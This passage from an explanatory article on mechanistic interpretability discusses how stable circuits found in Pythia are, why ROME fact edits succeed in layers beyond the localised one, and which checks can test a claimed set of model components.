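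The size of a circuit may be more reproducible than its membership. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits kept an average of 3.2% of connections for the rarest words tested and 2.5% for the most frequent, a smaller difference than their low overlap would suggest. If a researcher takes only the units common to all the sets as the location, those units may not be enough to produce the behaviour. In the same model, the connections found in every condition recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy.

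These circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLPs. Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits of dictionary features vary as much. They may vary more if a dictionary has split one property into many features, since a search then has more ways to represent the same information.

### Where edits succeed

If patching finds where a model stores a fact, editing that place should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning in 2022. They used activation patching to trace facts to MLP layers, then changed the facts with a method called ROME, which edits the matrix that projects an MLP's activations back into the residual stream:

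$$W' = W + a b^{T}.$$

For an activation $x$, the edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. Suppose $b \cdot x$ is large after "The Eiffel Tower" and close to zero after other subjects, and $a$ raises the logit of "Rome". The edited model will then place the tower in Rome, even if the original matrix did not contain the tower's location.

Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that edits to a fact also work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. A successful edit to a layer therefore does not confirm that patching found the right one.

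Later that year, Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation based on the unused pathways in MLPs. They showed that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL often has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction of the MLP's activations. They scored how far each intervention moved the new answer from its original probability towards certainty, with 1 as the maximum. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores, every score fell below 0.001. The full intervention's effect must therefore have depended on that part, as with the misleading patch on IOI. Conversely, a misleading patch implies that there is a weight edit with the same effect at the patched token. Makelov and colleagues expect successful edits to exist in many MLP layers, whether or not those layers help to recall the fact.

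Makelov and colleagues also learned separate directions for switching facts. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues criticise this experiment more than the algebra. A direction trained this way may only force one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

The original localisation may also be partly responsible for the mismatch, since its clear peak depended on corrupting the subject with noise. Hase and colleagues' result therefore does not show that a well-supported location is useless for editing. It does show that control and location are separate questions. Being able to steer a model's answer with a few features is useful in itself, but the model may normally produce the answer elsewhere.

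### Checks on a claimed set

The most basic check is to test the set on sentences not used in the search. Makelov and colleagues changed the names, objects, places and sentence templates between training and testing, and found that DAS overfitted when the training sentences contained few names. Testing on new sentences can reveal a set that worked by chance, but not one that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, since the misleading MLP direction in their study passed this test.

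Patching the whole component is a better check for an unused pathway. If patching a few directions has a large effect and patching the full activation has none, the smaller patch has probably created a signal that does not normally occur in the model. This comparison needs only one extra run for each sentence pair. It cannot detect the problem when the component is the entire residual stream, because copying the stream at every position always reproduces the target.

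Comparing a circuit with random sets of the same size tests whether the search found anything special. Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. A circuit that was itself a random set would have a 1 in 101 chance of doing so. This is a weak test, however, because most random sets will contain few relevant units. For dictionary features, a stricter test would draw the random sets only from features whose coefficients differ between the two runs, and would match the size of the edit as well as the number of features.

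Ablating the set tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Removing the circuits reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. This is good evidence that the task needs something in each circuit, but the low overlap between circuits suggests that it does not need every connection. If the behaviour survives, backups may have taken over, so the unedited model could still use the set.

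The test should also keep only the units in the claim. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. They recommend repeating the search on fresh samples and keeping the connections that most searches find, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments.

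In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned these criteria into formal tests of a circuit. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. They also cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.
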